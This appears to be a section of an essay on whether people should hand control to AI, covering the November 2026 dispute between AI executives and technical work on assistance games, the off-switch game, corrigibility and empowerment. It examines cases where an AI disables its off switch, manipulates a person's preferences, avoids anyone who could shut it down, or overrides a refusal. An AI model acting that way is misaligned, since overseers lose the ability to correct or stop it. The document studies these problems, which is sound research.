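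Ball's evidence against inevitability comes from the labour market. He thinks if you had described today's AI to a believer in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. This is some evidence that people and firms yield to AI more slowly than its abilities alone would suggest. It is weaker evidence about the company in Ball's example, which needs no human labour. Ball accepts that he could be wrong.

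Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject inevitability more firmly in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its largest economic effects to take decades, and think that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. But they are forecasting a world with advanced AI and without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually conceive it. They say they don't know what comes after that world, so their forecast gives little reassurance to anyone who thinks superintelligence is possible.

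Ball also argues that people ought to stay in charge. The Harvard Salient, a student magazine that attacked the lecture, gives the fuller account of this argument. It reports him saying that people built society and civilisation, that this history justifies their continued control, and that AI systems might join the conversation but would have to recognise it as a human one. Ball calls this attitude "human chauvinism". In August he had written, in *These Parchment Barriers*, that no amount of scientific discovery, technological progress or economic growth is worth the loss of long-run individual autonomy. This contradicts the premise that nothing outweighs the harm from worse decisions. New medicines are scientific discoveries, so it also commits Ball to accepting some avoidable deaths to preserve autonomy.

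Ball's main remedy, according to The Harvard Salient, is to stop building AI that could displace people. That would mean more regulation of data, clearer limits on the power of AI systems, restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He prefers agreements with companies and incentives to outright bans, which he fears would drive development underground, as happened with drugs. The Salient presents the loss of some liberal principles as part of this programme, while The Harvard Crimson reports only that they may have to go if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones. Ball also hopes people will use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded".

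The Harvard Salient replies that Ball never says what human rule is for. It argues that if human activity is valuable simply because it is human, a foolish choice is worth as much as a wise one. It also says Ball has no answer to someone who prefers good government by machines to bad government by people. In its view, AI states would take away people's freedoms, but would do so competently. The magazine prefers to defend human rule by appealing to virtue, and to use AI to make people freer and better at choosing well. It also asks who would receive Ball's expanded powers once only a few trusted people had the knowledge.

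The criticism works against a defence of human rule that rests only on belonging to our species. But virtue is a risky foundation too, since people often lack it and a machine might one day have more. Ball could answer by appealing to people's claim to run their own lives or to their complaint against living at another's mercy, neither of which depends on their choosing well.

### The dispute of November 2026

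In November the disagreement became a public quarrel between companies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Earlier that month, Altman had said that losing all agency, control and voice in return for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch".

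In an article published on 25 November, Mills cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She did not name her sources, and "some employees" could be a handful or most of the company. She also mentioned an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and reports that the phrase appeared in parentheses in a question about the company's vision of a better world. The phrase could have been a serious aim, a joke or a prompt for discussion, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants.

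Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the same reply, he distinguished governing society from automating tasks. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he added that people should be free to keep doing some things themselves even where AI is more efficient. Amodei therefore denies that better results are enough reason to hand over government, or some private activities, to AI.

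Mills had quoted several of his earlier remarks, some of which fit this position better than others. In February he told The New York Times that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That is consistent with this position, since driving is such a case. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and order human scientists around, which is a forecast about laboratories. He has also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. Using such weapons is harder to treat as an ordinary task, because the state's power to kill is a central part of government.

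The remark that fits worst is in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", also from 2024, where he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Much of what tax and welfare laws do is decide who gets what, so such systems would in effect be governing. But Amodei offered this as one possibility, and said that the AI's judgements could be "derived from human values". Mills also reports him saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Amodei cited his essays in his defence when he replied to Axios, but The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his previous remarks on the subject.

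Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

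The charge has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without people, but it applies to Anthropic too. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei described Anthropic's approach to automating tasks as not fundamentally different from its rivals'. He said there may need to be limits on AI building its own successors, but did not say where they should lie. Five days later, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people, which would be a real difference between the companies if OpenAI kept to it.

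All sides also had money at stake. Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, and they fell below their offer price on the day of the dispute. A company can easily promise customers and voters that they will stay in control. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say AI should not govern society, but they haven't agreed on which decisions count as governing.

### A button that trades control for abundance

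Altman's remark about cancer describes a small version of a trade that the columnist Ezra Klein had put to his readers a month earlier. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian text of a New York Times column of 18 October 2026, Klein asks Americans to imagine a big red button. If they press it, China becomes far more powerful than every other country, and its science and industry advance until Americans can barely understand what is happening at the frontier. In return, Americans become richer than ever, get new medicines, cheap energy and wonderful entertainment, and may not have to work. They can never regain the control they give up. Klein says AI's visionaries imagine a more extreme version of this world, with AI in China's place.

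Klein's most vivid example of the loss is his father, a mathematician. OpenAI's systems took an afternoon to solve two central problems in his father's field that had seemed completely out of reach. His father wrote to him that he was glad, for the first time, to be retired. Klein admits that he never understood his father's mathematics, and asks what changes if nobody understands the AI's. He still thinks the world would be fundamentally different if the frontier of knowledge belonged to machines.

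Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, describes Klein's answer as "a troubled maybe-not". Klein draws on the political thinker Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and concludes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". Fondacaro replies that this is a view from the top of society. He argues that most people already depend on things that only others understand, so the loss Klein describes falls mainly on the few at the frontier. He thinks the institutions and markets into which AI is introduced matter more.

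That is a fair reply about understanding but a weaker one about control. A bus driver who can't follow the mathematics of interest rates can still vote against the government that manages the economy, and the button would take away that power too.

The button combines several losses, and people may refuse it for different reasons. Some Americans would refuse because they distrust China, which has nothing to do with AI. Others would mind the inferiority just as much if they could reverse the deal. Still others would object only because the deal is permanent, and would gladly take the medicines and cheap energy if they could cancel it. A better test would offer people both a reversible deal and a permanent one. Those who accepted only the reversible deal would support delegating decisions but oppose handing them over permanently.

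Klein doesn't expect anyone to face such a choice. He thinks companies, armies and individuals are more likely to give up control through many small decisions that each seem sensible. Nobody would be asked whether they wanted the whole trade. And if there were a button, one person could press it for everyone else, however many objected.

### Legitimacy and accuracy

Your neighbour may be much better than you at planning a household budget. That is a reason to ask for her advice, but it doesn't entitle her to spend your salary, even if she is never wrong. The philosopher David Estlund argues similarly that knowing what the law should be doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. Legitimacy here means the right to make decisions that bind other people.

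Legitimacy matters most where people disagree about what would be better. In the hospital with one bed, two of the three families will be disappointed whatever the rule. Neither more accurate forecasts nor proof that the AI applied the rule correctly would give them a reason to accept the rule itself. They have some reason to accept it if a parliament they helped elect chose it after hearing their side and could change it next year. They may still think the rule is wrong, but they can then regard losing as bad luck in Pettit's sense.

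Obsolete applies the same standard to the decision to build such systems at all. Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Obsolete replies that any such process would have started by asking the public whether to build a machine that can replace human labour in general. Companies have asked smaller questions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers. Obsolete states as a certainty that no public would vote to build the machine. Nobody has held such a vote, so this is a guess. Societies have accepted many technologies without voting on them, but few of those could have ended people's control over their future. Obsolete argues that, even if machines could give everyone what they want, people who choose to give up particular decisions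 are in a very different position from people for whom a few technologists have made that choice permanently.

Defenders of handover can answer that accuracy sometimes makes authority legitimate. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Sailors who follow a good pilot through rocks are an example. A superintelligence might meet this condition across most of government. But Raz made an exception for matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. The question is then how much of government the exception covers. It plausibly covers choosing a triage rule but not working out how many nurses a ward needs.

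People could also make handover legitimate by voting for it. If a well-informed majority chose to give an AI permanent control of the health budget, it would be awkward to overrule them in the name of their right to decide. But people born later would have had no vote, and those who had voted would be unable to correct their mistake. Many parliaments avoid this problem when they let central banks set interest rates. They delegate the decision because the banks make it better, but they keep the power to change the law under which the banks operate.

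An AI that people had the power to remove could go on making its better decisions for as long as they left it in place. To keep that power, people would have to stay able to use it, and they would do harm whenever they used it wrongly. That harm could be very great. After one terrible accident, a frightened parliament might switch off a system that was saving 20,000 lives a year. A defender of handover could reasonably ask how having the same vote as everyone else had helped the people who died as a result.

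## Assistants that are unsure what people want

A parliament's vote to switch off a superintelligent AI system may achieve nothing unless the system goes along with it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI that has its own reason to accept correction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for this in his book *Human Compatible*. According to Wright's summary in *Humanity Compatible* (2023), Russell objects to giving machines fixed objectives because a very capable machine may pursue them in ways nobody foresaw. He proposes instead that machines pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, which would give them an incentive to seek guidance before acting.

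### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard version. The person knows her own preferences, written θ (theta), while the AI has only a probability for each possible θ. At every step, both see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, her action a_H, the AI's action a_R and her preferences θ. Each tries to maximize the total reward over time, and the AI revises its probabilities for θ as it watches her.

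The AI's goal is always to get a person what she wants, and only its beliefs about what she wants change. A robot that copied people's preferences, by contrast, would learn that they like coffee in the morning and start wanting coffee itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a person and a robot making office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the robot couldn't see her move and thought every θ equally likely, it would do best to make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. If it could learn θ first, what it made would be worth about 68 to her on average. That difference gives the robot a reason to watch her, or to ask her if it can, even though nobody programmed it to be curious.

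She also has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that took that choice at face value would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own work, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

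Finding the best strategies takes an enormous amount of computing in all but the smallest games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computing needed by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally. Most experiments still used about ten possible goals or fewer until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved the game to a version of Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Its assistant helps to build a house without having seen the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possibilities. The assistant uses a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves.

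A simulated human player working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, the simulated player needed 158 such actions, and the pair completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, but when the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

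Laidlaw and colleagues think this method avoids a fault in training AI on human ratings, now the usual way to train chatbots. Ratings sometimes reward deception because raters can be fooled. In the Minecraft game, the assistant's reward depends on whether the house matches the plan, so it gains nothing by fooling the player. But the researchers could calculate that reward only because they had a collection of finished houses to train on, and nobody has a similar collection of plans for how people want their lives to go.

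### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI can take an action at once, or propose it and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the value of the action as a random quantity that the person knows and the AI doesn't.

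Suppose an assistant is about to accept an offer for a man's flat. It thinks the sale is worth +10 to him with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If it accepts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for him to decide and he never makes a mistake, he allows the sale when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better by 4 because the assistant learns from his decision whether the sale is good for him.

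Now suppose he makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the sale is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when e is 0.4. If he is wrong more often than that, the assistant does better to sell without asking. The comparison changes as the assistant becomes more confident:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
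|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 0% | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.0 | 8.5 |

If a good action would help as much as a bad one would harm, an assistant that thinks an action is probably good should wait for its owner's approval only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60 per cent confidence, the assistant has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so even a careless owner is worth consulting. At 95 per cent, the owner is worth consulting only if he is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Over years with the same owner, an assistant will become surer of what he wants, while his own error rate may hardly change. This kind of deference therefore weakens as the AI learns, probably fastest in a superintelligence.

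Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the AI is certain of the person's preferences, it has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. They don't always consider this a defect, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

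An assistant can have reason to keep deferring until it is much surer if a mistake would lose far more than a good decision would gain. If a bad sale would cost the man 1,000 instead of 10, an assistant that was 95 per cent sure would expect to lose 40.5 by acting at once. If it waited for an owner who errs 10 per cent of the time, it would expect to gain about 3.6. It would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure before acting alone looked better than waiting. This offers some reassurance about catastrophes, provided that the AI recognises what could cause them.

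The man may also care about making the decision himself. Suppose he loses 1 point if the assistant sells without his consent, whatever the price. In the last row of the table, selling at once is then worth 8.0, while waiting for him is still worth 8.5. With these numbers the assistant would keep waiting at any confidence short of certainty. But if he erred 20 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth only 7.5 and the assistant would sell. The assistant treats his wish to decide as one preference among others and weighs it against his mistakes. It also has to estimate how strong that wish is, and it may conclude that he doesn't mind when he has only grown tired of questions.

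Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the AI can learn about the person's preferences only from the off switch. If it could learn them another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

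An overconfident assistant may be impossible to correct even if it pays close attention. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot helping someone finish a four-block shape, which can be wide or tall. Two blocks already form a tower. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 75 per cent sure that she wants the tall one.

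If she puts a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. That raises its probability for the wide shape only from 25 to 40 per cent, so it still puts the last block on top. If she protests by putting a block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it. In this game, she can't use the blocks to stop the robot once it is more than two thirds sure of the wrong goal.

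To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat her moves as signals. If she wanted the tall shape and knew how a literal-minded robot would interpret her, she would put her block on top to leave no doubt. So if she puts it at the side, the robot should conclude that she wants the wide shape, no matter how sure it was that she wanted the tall one. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works as the person's choices approach perfect rationality, provided that every goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside. People who are tired or confused may not signal so clearly, and they most need an assistant they can correct.

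### Changing preferences and ambiguous behaviour

The standard assistance game assumes that a person's preferences, θ, never change, but they do, and an assistant can change them. Suppose the woman making office supplies values paperclips and staples equally, so that the best the robot can do is make 50 of each, worth 50. If it could persuade her to care only about paperclips, it could make 90 of them, worth 90 by her new preferences. A robot scored by what she wants afterwards would therefore have a reason to manipulate her.

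They could instead score the assistant by her original preferences. Ninety paperclips are worth only 45 under those preferences, so the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her. But over a lifetime, this rule would hold a woman of sixty to what she wanted at thirty. A better rule might count only changes that she knows about and accepts on reflection, much like Buijsman and colleagues' minimum condition for authentic values. Someone has to decide which changes qualify, since the game contains no rule for this.

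*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with proven guarantees for an assistance game played over many rounds. The person's preferences can change, but only on a schedule fixed before play begins. In the long run, the person and the assistant together average at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in computing theory is false.

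The guarantee fails if preferences can react to what the players do. Suppose a person has three possible preferences but only two signals for them, and an opponent picks her preference each round after studying the history of play. The opponent can keep the assistant from guessing right more than half the time on average, even though some fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time. Real preferences are rarely chosen to defeat the assistant, so assistants may do better with people whose tastes respond to advice, but nobody has proved that they will.

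An assistant also often can't tell what someone wants from behaviour alone, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A man who spends €20 a week on lottery tickets may enjoy a few days of hope, or he may overestimate his chance of winning. Watching him buy more tickets wouldn't show which is true. In the first case a helpful assistant would buy the tickets for him, and in the second it would explain the odds.

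An assistant that is unsure what a gambler wants can ask him, or tell him the odds and see whether he stops. It can also do simple tasks, such as booking his dentist appointment, without a complete theory of his mind. But his answers are behaviour too, and he may be fooling himself. To interpret them, the assistant needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those have to come from somewhere other than his behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that a good assistant depends on an accurate model of how people act. If the designers' model is wrong, more data can make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

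An assistant that has correctly learned someone's aims may still help at the wrong moment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes what a person tends to value from their current condition, which helps determine whether assistance is appropriate. Someone doing a crossword wants to finish it, but an assistant that filled in the grid would spoil the puzzle. θ could include the pleasure of solving clues, but only if the designers or the assistant notice that it matters.

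### Weakness of will

Wright objects to Russell's model on Kantian grounds. She imagines that fear of pain leads her to decline medical treatment that would serve her overall good. According to Wright, an AI built to satisfy preferences can interpret this only as a mistake that she would correct if she had better information. A Kantian would say that she knows she ought to have the treatment but is giving in to fear.

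Wright worries that if a woman refused treatment out of fear, a preference-satisfying AI would conclude that she "really" wants it, and then force or manipulate her into it. Even if she strongly objected to manipulation, the AI would treat her like a child refusing medicine. A Kantian AI would first respect her refusal, then help her overcome her fear. The preference-satisfying AI might also help with her fear, but it would value her consent only as a means to her overall good.

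A defender of assistance games can answer that the mathematics doesn't require this interpretation. Designers could give the assistant a model in which people sometimes act against their own judgement out of fear. They could also let θ include a strong preference for having one's refusals respected. These changes would deal with many cases, but they wouldn't satisfy Wright, because the assistant would still weigh the refusal, and a large enough health benefit could outweigh it.

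The Kantian rule also requires the assistant to know less about the patient. A preference-satisfying assistant has to work out whether she refuses from fear, religious conviction or a considered dislike of hospitals, and her behaviour may look the same in each case. An assistant that follows the Kantian rule can respect every refusal without knowing the reason for it. However, some patients will then die of treatable diseases because they were frightened, including some who would have been grateful for more pressure.

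### Whether serving people's intentions can wear them down

*Position* (2024), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that even a truthful AI that does what people intend isn't good enough, because AI can influence what people intend. People might therefore approve of everything an AI does for them and still lose control of their lives, partly because its earlier help shaped what they now approve of. The paper proposes long-term human agency, roughly people's continuing ability to choose and control what happens to them, as a more robust standard. AI may have to pursue this as a separate goal and explicitly forecast how each interaction will affect people's future agency.

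A fair test of the argument is a case in which the assistant behaves well. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to manage her money, and it does exactly what she intends and never misleads her. At first, a month of her own management is worth 5 to her and a month of the assistant's is worth 7. Without practice, her ability falls by 1 per cent a month. After five years her own management would be worth about 2.7, so the assistant's advantage has grown from 2 to more than 4. Like the council with its health budget, she has drifted from delegation towards handover, although the assistant has never lied or disobeyed.

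The argument therefore works against assistants that take one request at a time, but it is weaker against an ideal assistance game. If the woman cares about being able to manage her own affairs in old age, that preference belongs in θ, and an assistant that looked far enough ahead would suggest that she do the accounts herself every few months, without needing a separate goal. However, she may never have mentioned this preference, and everything she does suggests that she doesn't have it. After five years she may really have lost it. A separate goal would protect her in those cases, where learning from her behaviour is least reliable.

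An assistant under orders to preserve her agency would also get in her way. She might be delighted to give up accounting for good and spend the time singing, but the assistant might keep handing the accounts back. She probably can't forecast the gradual loss of her own abilities, so the AI would have to do it, and she would have to trust the forecast. Finding out how quickly people lose agency this way would take more than a few months of studying users. Designers would also need a way to measure agency. One candidate is empowerment, or how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

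### What people would want if they knew more

If people's present wishes are an unreliable guide, an AI could serve the wishes they would have under better conditions. In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for humanity as a whole and called it coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly, were more like the people they hope to be, and had spent longer developing together. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

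In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a person chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wanted B. A helper could simply give him box B, but if it tells him where the diamond is instead, he gets the diamond and still makes the choice himself.

This is harder when the extrapolation changes more than a belief. The retired teacher already knew that his restaurant would probably fail, so better information might not change his mind. But a calmer version of him, less attached to old dreams, might not want a restaurant. A helper that stopped him for that reason would be overruling the actual man in favor of a hypothetical one. Similarly, a braver version of Wright's patient would accept the treatment she is refusing.

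The best defence of the proposal is that the standard comes from people rather than from the AI or the company that built it. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to keep humanity in charge of its own destiny. If wiser versions of people would insist on running their own lives, a system that served those extrapolated wishes would let people do so. But people's freedom would then depend on a calculation that they probably couldn't check, about versions of themselves whom nobody can consult. In Pettit's terms, the system would still dominate them if it could act on the result without their permission.

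People's extrapolated wishes might also conflict. The three groups of voters who disagreed about hospital beds might still disagree with perfect information and unlimited time, because they care about different things. If the system then did not act, the voters would have to settle the rule by ordinary political means. If it reported that they would eventually agree, they might reasonably ask whether that result depended on assuming that everyone's values would develop in the same direction.

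The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold describe a related problem with any AI that is morally better than people. They think safety requires such an AI, because people treat one another badly even by their own standards. It might end some of that behaviour, and they point out that losing the freedom to keep slaves or put children to work in factories was progress. But they fear people could end up in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well made that nobody notices them.

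A superintelligence could instead publish its account of what people would want as advice and let them vote on it. Anyone who would let the system act without a vote has to explain why the wishes of hypothetical people should count for more than those of the people who will live with the decision.

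## Assistants that aim to increase a person's power to act

Assistance games and extrapolated wishes both require an AI to work out what people want. Some researchers try to avoid this by having the AI increase people's power to act, whatever they want to do with it. For example, an assistant could repair a woman's powered wheelchair without knowing which room she plans to visit. To train an AI to do this, researchers need to measure how much power a person has. Most use empowerment, a quantity from information theory, the mathematics of communication.

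### Measuring influence in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single goal that could guide any animal or robot. They noticed that many things creatures seek give them more options. A bacterium with more sugar can reach more places, and a person with more money has more opportunities. Good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves open. But counting moves would be misleading, because two moves may have the same result, and the same move may have different results on different occasions.

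To deal with this, they treated actions as signals. If someone sends a signal down a noisy telephone line, the mutual information is how much the received signal reveals, on average, about the one sent. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Klyubin and colleagues applied this to a person's action, A, and what the person perceives afterwards, S:

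I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(a) is the chance that the person takes action a, p(s|a) is the chance that a leads to result s, and p(s) is the overall chance of s. The sum covers every combination of action and result. If actions make no difference to results, p(s|a) always equals p(s), so every logarithm is zero, which makes the mutual information zero.

Suppose the woman's wheelchair has one button for the kitchen and one for the bedroom. It always obeys, and she presses each button half the time. Each room has a probability of one half before she presses a button, and the result is certain afterwards. The mutual information between button and room is therefore log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. With eight buttons for eight rooms, each pressed equally often, it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

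Now suppose there are two rooms again, but 10 per cent of the time the wheelchair goes to the wrong one. The mutual information is

0.9 × log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

She loses nearly half a bit because her arrival in the kitchen no longer proves that she asked to go there. If the wheelchair stayed in the corridor when it failed, every failure would be obvious and she would still have 0.9 bits.

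If she always went to the kitchen, the mutual information would be zero, even though she could go to the bedroom whenever she liked. Klyubin and colleagues therefore define empowerment as the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

In the wheelchair examples, pressing the buttons equally often gives the maximum, so her empowerment is 1, 3 and 0.53 bits respectively. A can also stand for a sequence of actions and S for what she perceives afterwards, so her empowerment depends on the length of the sequence.

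Some later researchers use "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information given what the person actually does. If the woman chooses the kitchen 90 per cent of the time and the wheelchair works perfectly, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits, although her capacity is 1 bit. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because researchers can record what people do but can't easily search through everything they might do. However, anyone with firm habits gets a score near zero.

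### Helping without guessing the aim

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the appeal of empowerment with a robot that controls four doors. A person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C, because it needs to know what the person can do but not what they want. It would leave door A closed because it is too small for the person, and door D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

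This avoids two of the difficulties with assistance games. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether a man who buys lottery tickets enjoys the hope or misjudges the odds. It also has less reason to manipulate his preferences, because his channel capacity is the same whatever he prefers.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that empowerment could guide robots in general. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots must not harm people, must obey orders unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the first two laws. To follow these laws, a robot has to understand words such as "harm", which even lawyers argue about. Salge and Polani would give it three quantities to keep high instead:

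- The person's empowerment takes the place of the ban on harm. It falls to zero if the person dies.
- The influence of the person's actions on what the robot perceives takes the place of obedience. It is higher if the robot stays within reach and responds consistently.
- The robot's own empowerment takes the place of self-preservation.

In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximised it would go there even without a rule about lasers. But the person can pass only while the robot stays there. A calculation that assumes it will stay counts a path that depends on the robot's good will the same as any other. Pettit would say that a person whose options all depended on such a robot was still dominated by it.

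The robot's own empowerment would be the most worrying of the three quantities in a superintelligence. In another simulation, the robot shuts down when a person comes too close, which leaves it with zero empowerment. A robot that gave weight to its own empowerment would have a reason to avoid anyone who could switch it off. Salge and Polani don't offer the three quantities as a complete ethics. They suspect that maximising human empowerment over a long enough period could make the other two unnecessary, because people can do more with a robot that works and responds to them.

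### Experiments with games and programmers

Du and colleagues ran the first successful test of empowerment-based assistance with real users. They began with a simulated person trying to cross a grid to a goal that the assistant couldn't see. Heavy blocks trapped the person, and only the assistant could move them. They ran 100 trials with different goals to compare an assistant that maximised empowerment with one that guessed the goal from the person's moves.

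When four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the guessing assistant always succeeded if it had to choose between two possible goals and one was right. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time if the true goal wasn't on its list, and 50 per cent if it considered every space a possible goal. It typically failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither made further progress. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the guessing assistant had a short list that included the true goal.

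In the test with real people, 20 volunteers played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A computer copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the site. Each volunteer played 50 games with each of two copilots, in varying order, without knowing how they differed. Both copilots earned a reward for landing in the right place, and one also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17 per cent with the other.

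Computing true empowerment would have taken too long, so Du and colleagues' program simulated ten random futures at each moment and used the spread of the lander's final positions as a rough substitute. The copilot learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to fly, though players said they lost some control of the side thrusters. Players rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. These results support using empowerment as only part of an assistant's goal.

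The substitute worked badly in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a way to learn effective empowerment from experience. The method trains a neural network to distinguish the futures that followed a situation from futures taken from elsewhere in the data. To do this well, the network has to learn which states are likely to come next. Its internal summary of these likely states is called a successor representation.

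The network learns two such summaries, one that includes the person's latest action and one that leaves it out. The difference between the scores they give a future measures how much the action changed the chance of that future. In the example of the unreliable wheelchair, the woman's arrival in the kitchen has a probability of 0.9 if we know she pressed the kitchen button and 0.5 if we don't. The difference is log₂ (0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. The average of these differences over actions and futures is the mutual information, which the assistant learns by trial and error to make large. It aims for a high total over time, so it may accept less influence for the person now if they will have more later.

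Myers and colleagues also prove that empowerment is linked to getting what one wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times people's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state of the world and that their possible aims are spread evenly over those states. Real aims are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants to end up in most of those states. The guarantee also covers only an average over many possible aims, so it does not ensure any reward for a person with one particular aim.

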